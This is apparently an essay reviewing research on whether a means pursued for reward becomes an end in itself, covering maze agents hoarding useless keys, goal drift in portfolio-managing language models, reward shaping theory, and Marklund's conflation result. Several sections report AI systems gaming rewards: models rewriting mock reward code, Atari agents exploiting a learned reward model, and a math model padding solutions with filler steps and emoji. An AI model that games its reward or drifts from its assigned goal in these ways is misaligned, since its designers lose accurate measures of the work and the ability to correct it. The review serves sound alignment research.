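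### When strategies harden into values

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that human values in general develop out of strategies. People start with some early values and find strategies for achieving them. Over time these strategies become values themselves and lead to further strategies, which become values in turn. Ngo compares this to the evolution of genes. Plants have kept the genes for chlorophyll for so long that other genes seem to exist to pass them on. So many later genes depend on the chlorophyll genes that replacing them would break too much, even though evolution doesn't favor them for their own sake.

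On this view, there is no sharp line between means and ends. Goals vary in how easy they are to replace and how much power they have over other goals. Ngo also thinks the process is often good, because the new goals can satisfy the old ones while going well beyond them.

One objection is that many people never come to love the job they do for pay. If strategies became ends whenever they worked, decades of paid work should be enough to make people love their jobs. People also love some activities the first time they try them, before the activity has been a strategy for anything. The same critic allows that the claim fits some cases, mostly from childhood. Another objection is that means and ends really do differ, because only a means depends on beliefs, as the car keys did in Yudkowsky's example.

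The fusion conditions may explain why pay so often fails to make work an end. Someone paid monthly for 20 years gets 240 payments, which is plenty of repetition. But the other three conditions are only weakly met, because the money arrives up to a month after the work, other jobs would also provide it, and filing reports isn't much like anything people buy with their wages. A child who gets immediate praise for helping in the kitchen is better placed to come to value helping.

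Love at first try needs a different explanation. The activity is probably rewarding from the start, so nothing has to harden.

Money is a harder case for the theory. It serves many purposes, so it isn't uniquely tied to any one of them, and people often spend it long after they earn it. Yet some people keep accumulating money they will never use. They may like the security or status it brings, in which case it is still a means. If they value money for itself, repetition can sometimes be enough without the other conditions, and the theory doesn't specify how much each condition counts.

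The token meets most of the conditions. It reliably precedes the prize by one step, nothing else opens the box, and the agent fetches it every round, although it isn't much like a prize. The theory would therefore predict that a person would become fairly attached to it. Researchers could test this by paying people for two equally dull tasks, immediately for the first and a month later for the second, until both were familiar. They could then stop paying for both, make sure everyone knew it, and offer a small sum for doing something else. Anyone who still chose the first task would be giving up money for it, which few of the people in these studies had to do.

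There is strong evidence, at least for well-trained rats, that animals and people persist with a means after its outcome has lost its value. The evidence that the means has become an end is much weaker, because few experiments combine correct beliefs, a fresh taste of the outcome, time to think and a better alternative. The ice cream experiment and the patients' preference for their practiced sequence come closest, but a stored valuation or an unnoticed benefit could still explain either one.

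## Evidence from trained AI systems

It is hard to rule out that a rat or a person always enjoyed an activity, or got some unnoticed benefit from it. Researchers who train an artificial agent choose its rewards, so they know which objects were only a means to reward.

### More keys than chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. An agent picked up a key by walking over it. Walking into a chest with a key opened the chest and used up the key. Agents were rewarded only for opening chests.

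The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and an agent that took every key it saw did well. The researchers then moved the agents to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent tried to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this instead of opening chests.

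The behavior was consistent across ten training runs. Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agents collected. They do report much lower reward than in the training mazes, but the difference isn't a clean measure of how much reward the agents lost by collecting extra keys, because the two kinds of maze may differ in how many chests an agent can open.

These agents seem to collect keys for their own sake. Each maze had a new layout, so they couldn't have reached the keys by repeating old movements. But they weren't learning during the test, and none of their training mazes had more keys than chests. The surplus was visible on the screen, but they had never had a reason to use that information.

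An outdated value estimate probably isn't the direct cause. The agents had an actor that picks each move and a critic that estimates the value of the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, but the trained actor doesn't use them to choose moves. The two parts can even learn different things, as Langosco and colleagues found in a game where the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the coin itself had almost no effect on them. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases, away from the positions the critic rated highest.

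So the actor in the key mazes had either a general rule for chasing keys or something that deserves to be called a goal of having them. The fresh-planning test might tell these apart, but nobody can tell a maze agent that half the keys are useless and ask it to plan again. The harm here was small, but Marklund and colleagues show that treating a means as an end can have very bad results in some environments.

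*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another experiment, in which a means lost its use partway through an episode. Agents gathered apples and could pick up shields for protection against monsters. In longer episodes, agents trained only on 25-step episodes often destroyed all the monsters, which made the shields useless. They then shifted somewhat from shields toward apples, but still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones, because they had already met situations without monsters.

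In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this experience an agent needs. They built a new version of keys and chests in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents kept collecting too many keys unless that share was at least about 10%.

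A few such mazes may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score in any maze is 1, and 1% of the training mazes have surplus keys. An agent that always chases keys would average only 0.01 below the best possible score, even if it scored nothing in those mazes. Training seldom finds a perfect policy, so it can easily produce this one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better with an algorithm that looks for mazes where the agent scores far below the best possible score and trains it on them. When they gave the algorithm the best score for each maze, its strongest version worked even if only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. But when it had to estimate the best score from what agents had achieved so far, that version did worse than standard training on keys and chests.

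Agents can therefore learn to treat keys as a means to an end if they encounter useless keys often enough during training. What happens when rewards change after an agent has formed a goal is a separate question.

### Goals that outlast their rewards

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one goal, then on another, and checked what remained of the first. Each agent saw a small maze as an image and learned to walk to an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step carried a penalty of 0.1.

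With three colors and four shapes, there were 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a different second goal, for another 3 million steps. This produced 12 agents trained on one goal and 96 trained on two, or 108 in all.

The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added a new color and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Training had not taught the agents to choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically.

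Instead, most of their choices fit a ranking. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The larger the gap between two scores, the more often the agent should choose the higher one. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of cases. (This figure also covers 190 further agents, which trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of their mazes.)

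Agents usually kept a clear preference for features of their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses learned to prefer crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the agents trained on two goals, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it would have if it had appeared in neither.

An old preference could also interfere with learning a new one. When an agent trained on one red object and then on red crosses, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. If an animal already knows that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

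### Predicting which goals last

Brown and Young explain both effects with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. The agents' networks have 4.8 million parameters, but the model describes each agent with just ten numbers, one for each color and shape. These numbers, *w*, change as the agent trains. A fixed table, *S*, sets how quickly agents learn about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the others. An object with features φ then has the value

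v = φ · Sw

If it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training raises the value of the goal until

v = 1/τ

where τ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. Brown and Young's estimate of τ is about 0.7, so the value stops rising at about 1.4, when the agent reaches its goal about 80% of the time.

A simplified version shows where the two effects come from. Suppose every feature's value starts at 0, agents learn about all features equally quickly, and learning about one doesn't affect the others. An agent that trains on red diamonds has to raise their total value from 0 to 1.4, so red and diamond each rise to 0.7.

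The agent then trains on red crosses. These already have a value of 0.7 because they are red, so the total only has to rise by another 0.7. Red and cross share the increase equally, so red rises to 1.05 and cross to 0.35. An agent trained only on red crosses would have given cross a value of 0.7. Diamond is still at 0.7, so in a maze with a black diamond and a black cross, the agent prefers the diamond even though it trained on crosses more recently.

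The diamond keeps its value because the second stage contains no diamonds, so the agent never learns that they no longer bring reward. Brown and Young's analysis of persistence excludes agents that trained with a second object in the maze, so it doesn't show how long an old goal lasts once an agent encounters it and gets no reward. In their model, an unrewarded object loses value if it competes with the rewarded one.

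The full model predicts the agents' choices fairly well. Brown and Young measure its error with a loss that is 0 for perfect predictions. On agents left out of the fitting, the loss was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing. This is close to the 0.125 they would get by fitting a separate value for every feature of every agent, and their model uses only 57 adjustable settings for all 298 agents instead of 2,980. It correctly predicts which object an agent will choose more often in 88% of cases, or 79% if we ignore episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

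The model also works for kinds of training it wasn't fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal, it predicted the choices of agents with two goals much better than guessing. A version that considered only the most recent goal had a loss of 0.207, but one that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, at 0.155. An agent's earlier goals therefore affect its choices a good deal, though their order matters much less on average.

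The study used one network design and one training method, with a single run for each sequence of goals. The more important limit for the collector is that the first goals were rewarded directly. Reaching a blue diamond gave a reward of 1, so the diamond was an end from the start. The experiment shows that learned goals can persist after the reward for them stops, but it doesn't show that a means can turn into an end.

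With a small change, the experiment would test this. In the first stage, the blue diamond could open a door to a red cross, and only the cross would earn a reward. The researchers could then remove the door and see whether the agent still went for diamonds when it could get something better.

### Language models

Researchers can give a language model the correct beliefs that the fresh-planning test requires by telling it in text that a means has stopped working. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its destination every time.

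They then removed the door. The key was now useless, and the model could see the whole maze, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were the best available, and 75% of the rest took it toward the key. In a maze with two equally short paths, one of them with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It also reached its destination slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

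The researchers only gave the model instructions and didn't train it on these mazes, so it hadn't learned from rewards that this key was valuable. They suspect its earlier training had linked keys with progress in games. If so, the model is an estimator that applies a general valuation without checking it, much like the people who worked for extra points and got an ice cream they liked less.

Some of the detours may also have been mistakes. In ordinary mazes, Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity, and on average 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. The model could still have a weak attachment to keys, but before counting that as a new goal, researchers would need to tell the model clearly that the key is useless and see whether it still goes for the key.

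*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for means and ends in language models' stated preferences. The researchers repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500. Larger models answered more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

The researchers also wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. For example, working hard might lead to a promotion 70% of the time and not working hard 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 1 and no promotion 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. A model that also valued hard work for its own sake would rate it above 0.7. Larger models' preferences fit such calculations better, which suggests that they value some situations for what they lead to. The fit was much worse when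 the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

Consistent preferences are not evidence for or against the collector, because the collector's preferences are also consistent. The scenarios are more relevant, and they count somewhat against the idea that large models generally treat means as ends. But no outcome lost its value during the study, so the study doesn't show whether the models would stop valuing hard work if it no longer led to anything of value.

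Long conversations provide more direct evidence of drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), models managed stock portfolios. A system prompt gave each model a goal, such as low emissions, but for part of the conversation the model pursued a different, instrumental goal, such as profit. The longer this phase lasted, the further the models' stated goals moved from the original one. Some models described a mixture of the two, such as a balanced portfolio of profitable and low-emission stocks.

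This resembles a means becoming an end, but the drift came from the conversation's text, not from a change to the network, so a new conversation would remove it. The models may have continued the pattern of their recent trades, as in a habit. They may also have taken a long run of profitable trades as evidence that somebody wanted profits, a false belief that a clear reminder could correct. Only a model that kept pursuing profit after such a reminder would look like a collector.

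In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing the intended task. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks where this was possible. In rare but measurable cases, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. A rewarded strategy had spread to a new situation, but rewriting the code was still a way to get reward, so the result doesn't show that the strategy had become an end in itself.

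### A devaluation test for language models

Schulz and Scheuber propose a more suitable experiment. Two identical copies of a language-model agent learn from rewards which response to each cue produces which outcome. One copy trains briefly and the other for a long time. The researchers then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agents or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment. Finally, the agents choose again without feedback, as in the experiments with rats.

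Another copy gets no training and is only given a description of the training history. This control is necessary because language models are trained on a great deal of text about habits and could produce the expected behavior from the description alone. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described AI systems in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies that used models trained on text included a test that ruled out this kind of explanation.

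The experiment compared two explanations of compulsive behavior. If the cause is an overly strong habit, the agent should ignore the change only after long training, and it should still know which response produces which outcome. Disabling the part of the network that links cues directly to responses should make it take the change into account again. If the cause is weak planning, the agent should ignore the change even after brief training and know less about the outcomes, and disabling that part shouldn't help.

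A collector would fit neither description, since it can plan well and know exactly what each response produces. To include it, the researchers could add an object whose only use is to lead to the outcome, as the token leads to the prize. They would also need to offer a better alternative and give the agent time to plan. The three explanations then predict different results:

| Why the agent goes for the object | Outcome loses its worth without comment | Agent knows this and has time to plan | Usual route to the object is also closed |
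|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated estimate | May continue | Chooses the alternative | Chooses the alternative |
| Habit | Continues | Chooses the alternative, or repeats the old response by mistake | Doesn't look for another route |
| New end | Continues | Continues | Finds another route |

The object should be unfamiliar, because a model may already associate keys or coins with success. The researchers should say only that the outcome is worthless, without telling the agent to stop, since an obedient agent might stop even if it still valued the object. Some rats changed their behavior only after they tasted the pellets again, so the agent should have a chance to experience the worthless outcome before the test.

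Schulz and Scheuber have used part of this method. For an earlier preprint, they trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, so the history of rewards had left a lasting difference in the network. They haven't yet run the devaluation experiment, and nobody else appears to have published results from it.

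## How much harm a valued means does

If an agent comes to value a means for its own sake, the harm can range from none to the worst possible result. The collector in the token example lost nothing while the box was full, but lost 2 a round once it was empty. Other agents do much worse even though the prize is still there.

In some problems, rewarding an agent for a means does little harm, and designers have relied on this for decades. A person normally values a means because it leads somewhere good, so the reward can guide the agent to do the task as a person would. Marklund and colleagues reject this as a general rule.

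### A reward that cancels

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task can take a very long time to learn. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle and rewarded it for moving closer to its goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it got a reward each time it approached the goal and no penalty when it moved away.

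Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward at each step:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent now gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it leaves. To see why this can't change the best policy, write out the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounted as usual:

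[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). Each later bracket cancels part of the one before it in the same way. After N steps, all that remains is

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever, the potentials are bounded, and γ is below 1. The second term depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can change. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best.

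In the token example, suppose holding a token has a potential of 10 and everything else has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 for fetching the token, then loses 10 one step later when it uses the token on the box. Discounted to the time of the choice, that loss is 9, which cancels the gain. If the box is empty, the trip is worth 0 in total and the agent picks the berries. The agent can't gain by keeping the token forever either, because it loses 10 − 9 = 1 at each step it holds the token, and the discounted sum of those losses is also 9.

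The proof doesn't require the potentials to be sensible. A designer could give a high potential to a useless object without changing the best policy.

Potential-based reward shaping requires care when an episode ends, because the last state's potential is not cancelled by a later term. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can finish at a goal worth 100 with a potential of 10, or at a goal worth 0 with a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent picks the worthless goal. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem.

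Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this converse depends on an assumption about how states lead to one another. Other added rewards don't always do harm, since a collector that valued the token at only 1 still chose the berries.

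Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Given the same experiences, both update their estimates by the same amounts. They also make choices in the same way if those choices depend only on the differences between their estimates. So an agent with this kind of bonus for tokens is equivalent to one that started with a high estimate of their value, which experience can correct.

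The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, and a badly chosen potential can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that if an agent's starting estimates are too low, it may need time that grows exponentially with the problem's size just to find a goal.

### A small liking in a smooth problem

A liking that never gets paid back does change the choice, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose a worker answers email because it helps with the rest of the job. The best amount is a* hours a day, and the loss from spending a hours instead is

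½(a − a*)²

The worker then comes to like email itself, by θ for each hour. They now maximize

θa − ½(a − a*)²

The slope of this expression is θ − (a − a*), which is zero when a = a* + θ. The worker therefore spends θ hours too long on email, for a true loss of θ²/2. If θ is 0.1, that means six extra minutes a day and a loss of 0.005. Doubling the liking to 0.2 quadruples the loss, but only to 0.02. The loss is small because the curve is almost flat near its peak.

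The worker doesn't notice even this small loss. The extra six minutes of email add 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 by their current objective and take 0.005 from other work, so by that objective the worker is 0.005 better off. A routine-follower who was six minutes away from the best choice would also lose 0.005 a day, but would correct the mistake after looking into it. This worker would find nothing to correct however carefully they looked, so the loss continues and adds up to 5 over 1,000 days.

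The harm depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the loss is ½k(a − a*)², a liking of θ moves the choice by θ/k and causes a loss of θ²/(2k). With k at 0.05, the same liking of 0.1 adds two hours of email a day and causes a loss of 0.1, which is 20 times the earlier loss. As k approaches zero, the choice moves further from a* until the worker does nothing but email.

### A means worth staying at

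Marklund and colleagues built a problem in which a fairly small liking for the means leads to the worst possible result. It has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* gives −1, and the *terminal goal* gives a large prize, M. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent can move or stay.

When the agent tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. From the instrumental goal, moving always leads to the terminal goal, while staying incurs a penalty of 1 per step. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state. The agent maximizes its average reward per step, without discounting.

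Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at each goal. This cycle averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step. Staying in the common state forever earns 0, and staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 a step, which is the worst any policy can do.

Now suppose the agent maximizes a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. This proxy is correct except that it gives x instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. Staying there earns x a step by the proxy, while the full cycle earns (20 + x)/102. Staying is better if

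x > 20/101, or about 0.198

When x is 0.15, the agent still goes round the cycle and loses nothing. When x is 1, the proxy reward is 1 a step for staying at the instrumental goal and only 0.21 a step for going round the cycle, so the agent stays there forever and its true reward is −1 a step. The prize is available throughout, and the agent could collect it on its next move.

Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error *conflation*, meaning that the proxy mixes reward with value. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state under the best policy. Because there is no discounting, they measure value by how much more reward follows from a state than the long-run average would provide. A proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if

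c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c, some k and a β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. If β is 0.1, the proxy is in effect nine parts reward and one part value.

If we set the value of the common state at 0, the values in the example are as follows:

| State | Reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.05 | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
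|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 | 19.98 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three but nearly the highest value, because the prize is one step away, so even a little conflation raises its proxy reward a lot. The agent still collects the prize at β = 0.05 but stays at the instrumental goal at β = 0.1, with the switch at about β = 0.061.

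Theorem 1 of the paper extends this result to any degree of conflation, however small, in the three-state problem. If the prize M is large enough and the chance ε of leaving the common state is small enough, every policy that is optimal for a proxy with at least that much conflation has a true average reward of −1. Roughly, the agent gets stuck once β is above 1/M + ε. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/10,000, a β of about 0.0011 is enough.

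The values that cause the harm here would be harmless if used as potentials. Suppose we keep the true reward and add V*(next state) − V*(current state) at each step, with the values at full strength. The agent gains 18.6 on reaching the instrumental goal and 1.2 on reaching the terminal goal, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state. These additions cancel, so the agent still earns 19 in total over the cycle. Staying at the instrumental goal adds 18.6 − 18.6 = 0, so the agent still earns −1 a step there.

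Over any T steps, these additions total at most 19.8, so they average at most 19.8/T per step, which is less than 0.02 after 1,000 steps. The same cancellation therefore leaves the best policy unchanged when the agent maximizes its average reward, although Ng and colleagues' proof for discounted rewards doesn't apply directly. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) extends the method to average-reward problems, with potentials that can also depend on the agent's action.

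With a difference in value, the agent gets a reward once for arriving and a penalty for leaving, so it gets nothing more by staying. If the proxy contains the value itself, the agent is rewarded again at every step it stays. In the example, mixing in just 7% of the value this way is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal.

### Why one choice shifts and the other jumps

The worker's liking for email moved their choice by a few minutes, while the agent in the three-state problem gave up the prize altogether. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that fits this difference.

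A policy's average reward depends only on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If an agent spends 1% of its time in a state, the reward there contributes 1% of its size to the average. So average reward is linear in these frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, the frequencies an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomizes.

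A linear function on such a solid always has a maximum at a corner. A small change in the reward tilts the function, and usually the same corner stays highest. If the tilt passes a certain angle, a different corner becomes highest and the best policy jumps to it.

The policies in the three-state problem form a triangle, whose corners are staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal, and going round the cycle. The triangle is very flat because no policy can spend more than 1/102 of its time at the terminal goal. A small reward for being at the instrumental goal is therefore enough to make staying there score higher than going round the cycle, which includes the terminal goal.

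The worker's problem has infinitely many options, and those next to the best one are nearly as good. When the liking for email changes which option is best, the new best option is right beside the old one. But in the three-state problem, the next corner is a completely different way of behaving.

This gives the losses a different pattern as the liking grows. Let θ now be the extra reward for the means in both problems, with k at 1 for the worker:

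| Extra reward for the means (θ) | Worker's loss per day | Three-state agent's loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.605 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.845 | 1.19 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 1.19 |

The values in the two columns are on different scales and can't be compared. But the worker's loss grows steadily, which gives an observer some chance of noticing it early. The three-state agent performs perfectly until θ is about 1.2 and then does as badly as possible. Someone monitoring only its performance would get no warning that its objective was drifting.

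Jumps of this kind don't always do harm. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimized the proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward. Their proxies were random mixtures rather than mixtures of reward and value, so the figure doesn't measure how often conflation does harm.

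They also found a way to stop optimizing before the true reward can start to fall, if the designer knows a limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward. It worked in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

### What makes the harm severe

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make it sensitive to conflation:

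1. Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Changing the three-state example shows what each property contributes. Suppose ε is 1, so the agent leaves the common state at once. The cycle then takes three steps and earns 19/3, or about 6.3, per step. The agent would stay at the instrumental goal only if the proxy reward there were above 10. No degree of conflation raises it that high, so the agent keeps collecting prizes even when β = 1 and the proxy is pure value.

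If the wait is long again but the agent can't stay at the instrumental goal, it can collect its extra reward there only once per cycle, which gives it another reason to keep going round the cycle. If it can stay, but the true reward there is 0 instead of −1, it loses about 0.2 per step by staying instead of 1.2.

Marklund and colleagues use arcade games as examples outside their own model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. A network learned to predict reward from comparisons between short clips of play, and the agents maximized the predicted reward.

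In one of the games, Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward function rewarded the top rung because it was near the key. The agent could collect that reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and kept earning predicted reward without catching him. It sometimes jumped toward the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues attribute these jumps to a different fault, a learned reward for almost catching him.

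The games fit the two properties well, but it is less clear that anyone confused a means with an end. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program rather than a person compared the clips, and it judged them by the true score. If the ladder agent learned from such comparisons, no person's anticipation of the key affected them. The network might still have assigned reward to the ladder, because it only had to predict which clip had the higher total reward and could have placed some of that reward in the moments just before the agent earned it.

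Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures of this kind only when they froze the reward network and trained a new agent on it. In three games, including these two, the predicted reward then rose while the real score collapsed. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, new labels marked the useless behavior as bad soon after it became common. That remedy requires somebody to keep judging the agent by the original objective.

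Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A therapist rewarded for each short success might repeat the one-minute exercise forever, since a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward. They acknowledge that a company would presumably notice and fix this, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

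The paper proves Theorem 1 only for the three-state problem and leaves a more general theorem to future work. According to the paper, real reward functions are also likely to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value, and the outcomes in the arcade games were not catastrophic.

### Scoring each step of a solution

Experiments with language models compare rewarding a level with rewarding a difference more directly. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on math problems. The model got a reward for each correct answer, and in some versions a second network also scored every step of its reasoning.

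To train this second network, they had a model complete each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as good if any attempt reached the right answer. The scores therefore reflect how promising a partial solution is, which makes them closer to values than to rewards.

The model's accuracy on a standard set of competition problems depended heavily on how they used the scores:

| Training | Accuracy |
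|---|---|
| None | 24.90% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Plus the sum of the step scores | 11.16% |
| Plus differences between neighboring step scores | 30.68% |

When each step earned its own score, the model learned to add pointless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. One solution reached a total score of 146 this way. The 11.16% figure comes from the first of five rounds of training because the model got even worse later.

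This case has both of the properties that Marklund and colleagues describe. The model can give a final answer only once per problem, but it can add as many filler steps as it has room for. The scoring network should not have given any credit to an emoji, but even a perfect network would have left an incentive to add filler. Repeating a correct step leaves a solution as promising as before, so an accurate score would stay high and the model could earn it again by repeating the step.

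In the version with differences, each step earned its own score minus the next step's score. Most of the scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving a total equal to the first step's score, which is at most 1. A correct answer earned 5, so padding could no longer earn more than a correct answer. This prevented the harm, but accuracy was almost the same as with no step scores. Gao and colleagues got a somewhat better result, 31.44%, by also capping the scores.

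*Stop Summation* (2025) instead values a partial solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps, so adding steps can't raise its value. The paper also reports the opposite failure, in which one way of comparing solutions took more reward from those with more steps and the model learned to put its entire solution into a single step.

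## Which economic results about inertia and revision carry over

A proof about sticky decisions uses the agent's objective only at particular steps. To check whether a result holds for the collector, we can replace *u* with *w* at each of those steps and see what still follows. Some results still hold because they only require the agent to have some objective when it chooses. Others hold as statements about *w*, but the outcomes they describe may be bad as judged by *u*. A few compare choices at two different times and can fail if the objective changes in between.

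### The form of choice and the amount of thought

The derivation of the logit formula from rational inattention doesn't depend on how the agent got its utilities. If its objective has moved, the formula still holds with *w* in place of *u* in the exponents, and the default probabilities now depend on *w* too. The collector's choices therefore follow the same formula as anyone else's, but it switches to the alternative at a different point. Suppose the box is empty, the token is worth 2 by *w*, and the default probabilities are equal. The collector favors the alternative only if it is worth more than 2, whereas an agent planning by *u* would favor any alternative worth more than 0.

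Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a prediction that agents think harder when more is at stake. It also carries over, as long as we measure the stakes by *w*. Doubling every *w* has the same effect as halving λ, the penalty per unit of information. Raising the stakes as measured by the original objective may have no effect, because information is worth something to an agent only if it might change what the agent does.

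*Rational Inattention Lecture 1* (Dean, 2022) describes a firm that must set a high, average or low price without knowing how strong demand is. Without more information, its best choice is the average price, for an expected profit of 1/2. With market research, it would set a high price after one result and a low price after the other, raising its expected profit to 11/6, so the research is worth 4/3. The research would be worth nothing if the firm still chose the average price after either result.

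For the routine-follower, looking into the box is like the market research. Looking cost it 3, it had ten rounds left, and switching to berries would gain it 2 a round if the box was empty, so it looked once the chance of an empty box passed 15%. Now give the agent a liking of θ for the token itself. Switching then gains it only 2 − θ a round by its current objective, and it looks only if the chance of an empty box is above

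3 / (10 × (2 − θ))

With a θ of 1, the threshold rises to 30%. With a θ above 1.7, it passes 100%, so the agent never looks. Once θ reaches 2, looking wouldn't help the agent decide between tokens and berries at all, because it would never choose the berries, whatever it found. The more it likes tokens, the less it gains from checking whether they still serve their old purpose.

It may have another reason to look, since knowing that the box is empty saves it the trouble of trying to open it. This provides a useful sign. A collector that hears the box is empty will stop going to the box but keep fetching tokens. It will also go on paying for information about where the tokens are. (An agent that is sure the box is full won't look either, so the tester should first make it doubt this.)

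### When cheaper thinking makes things worse

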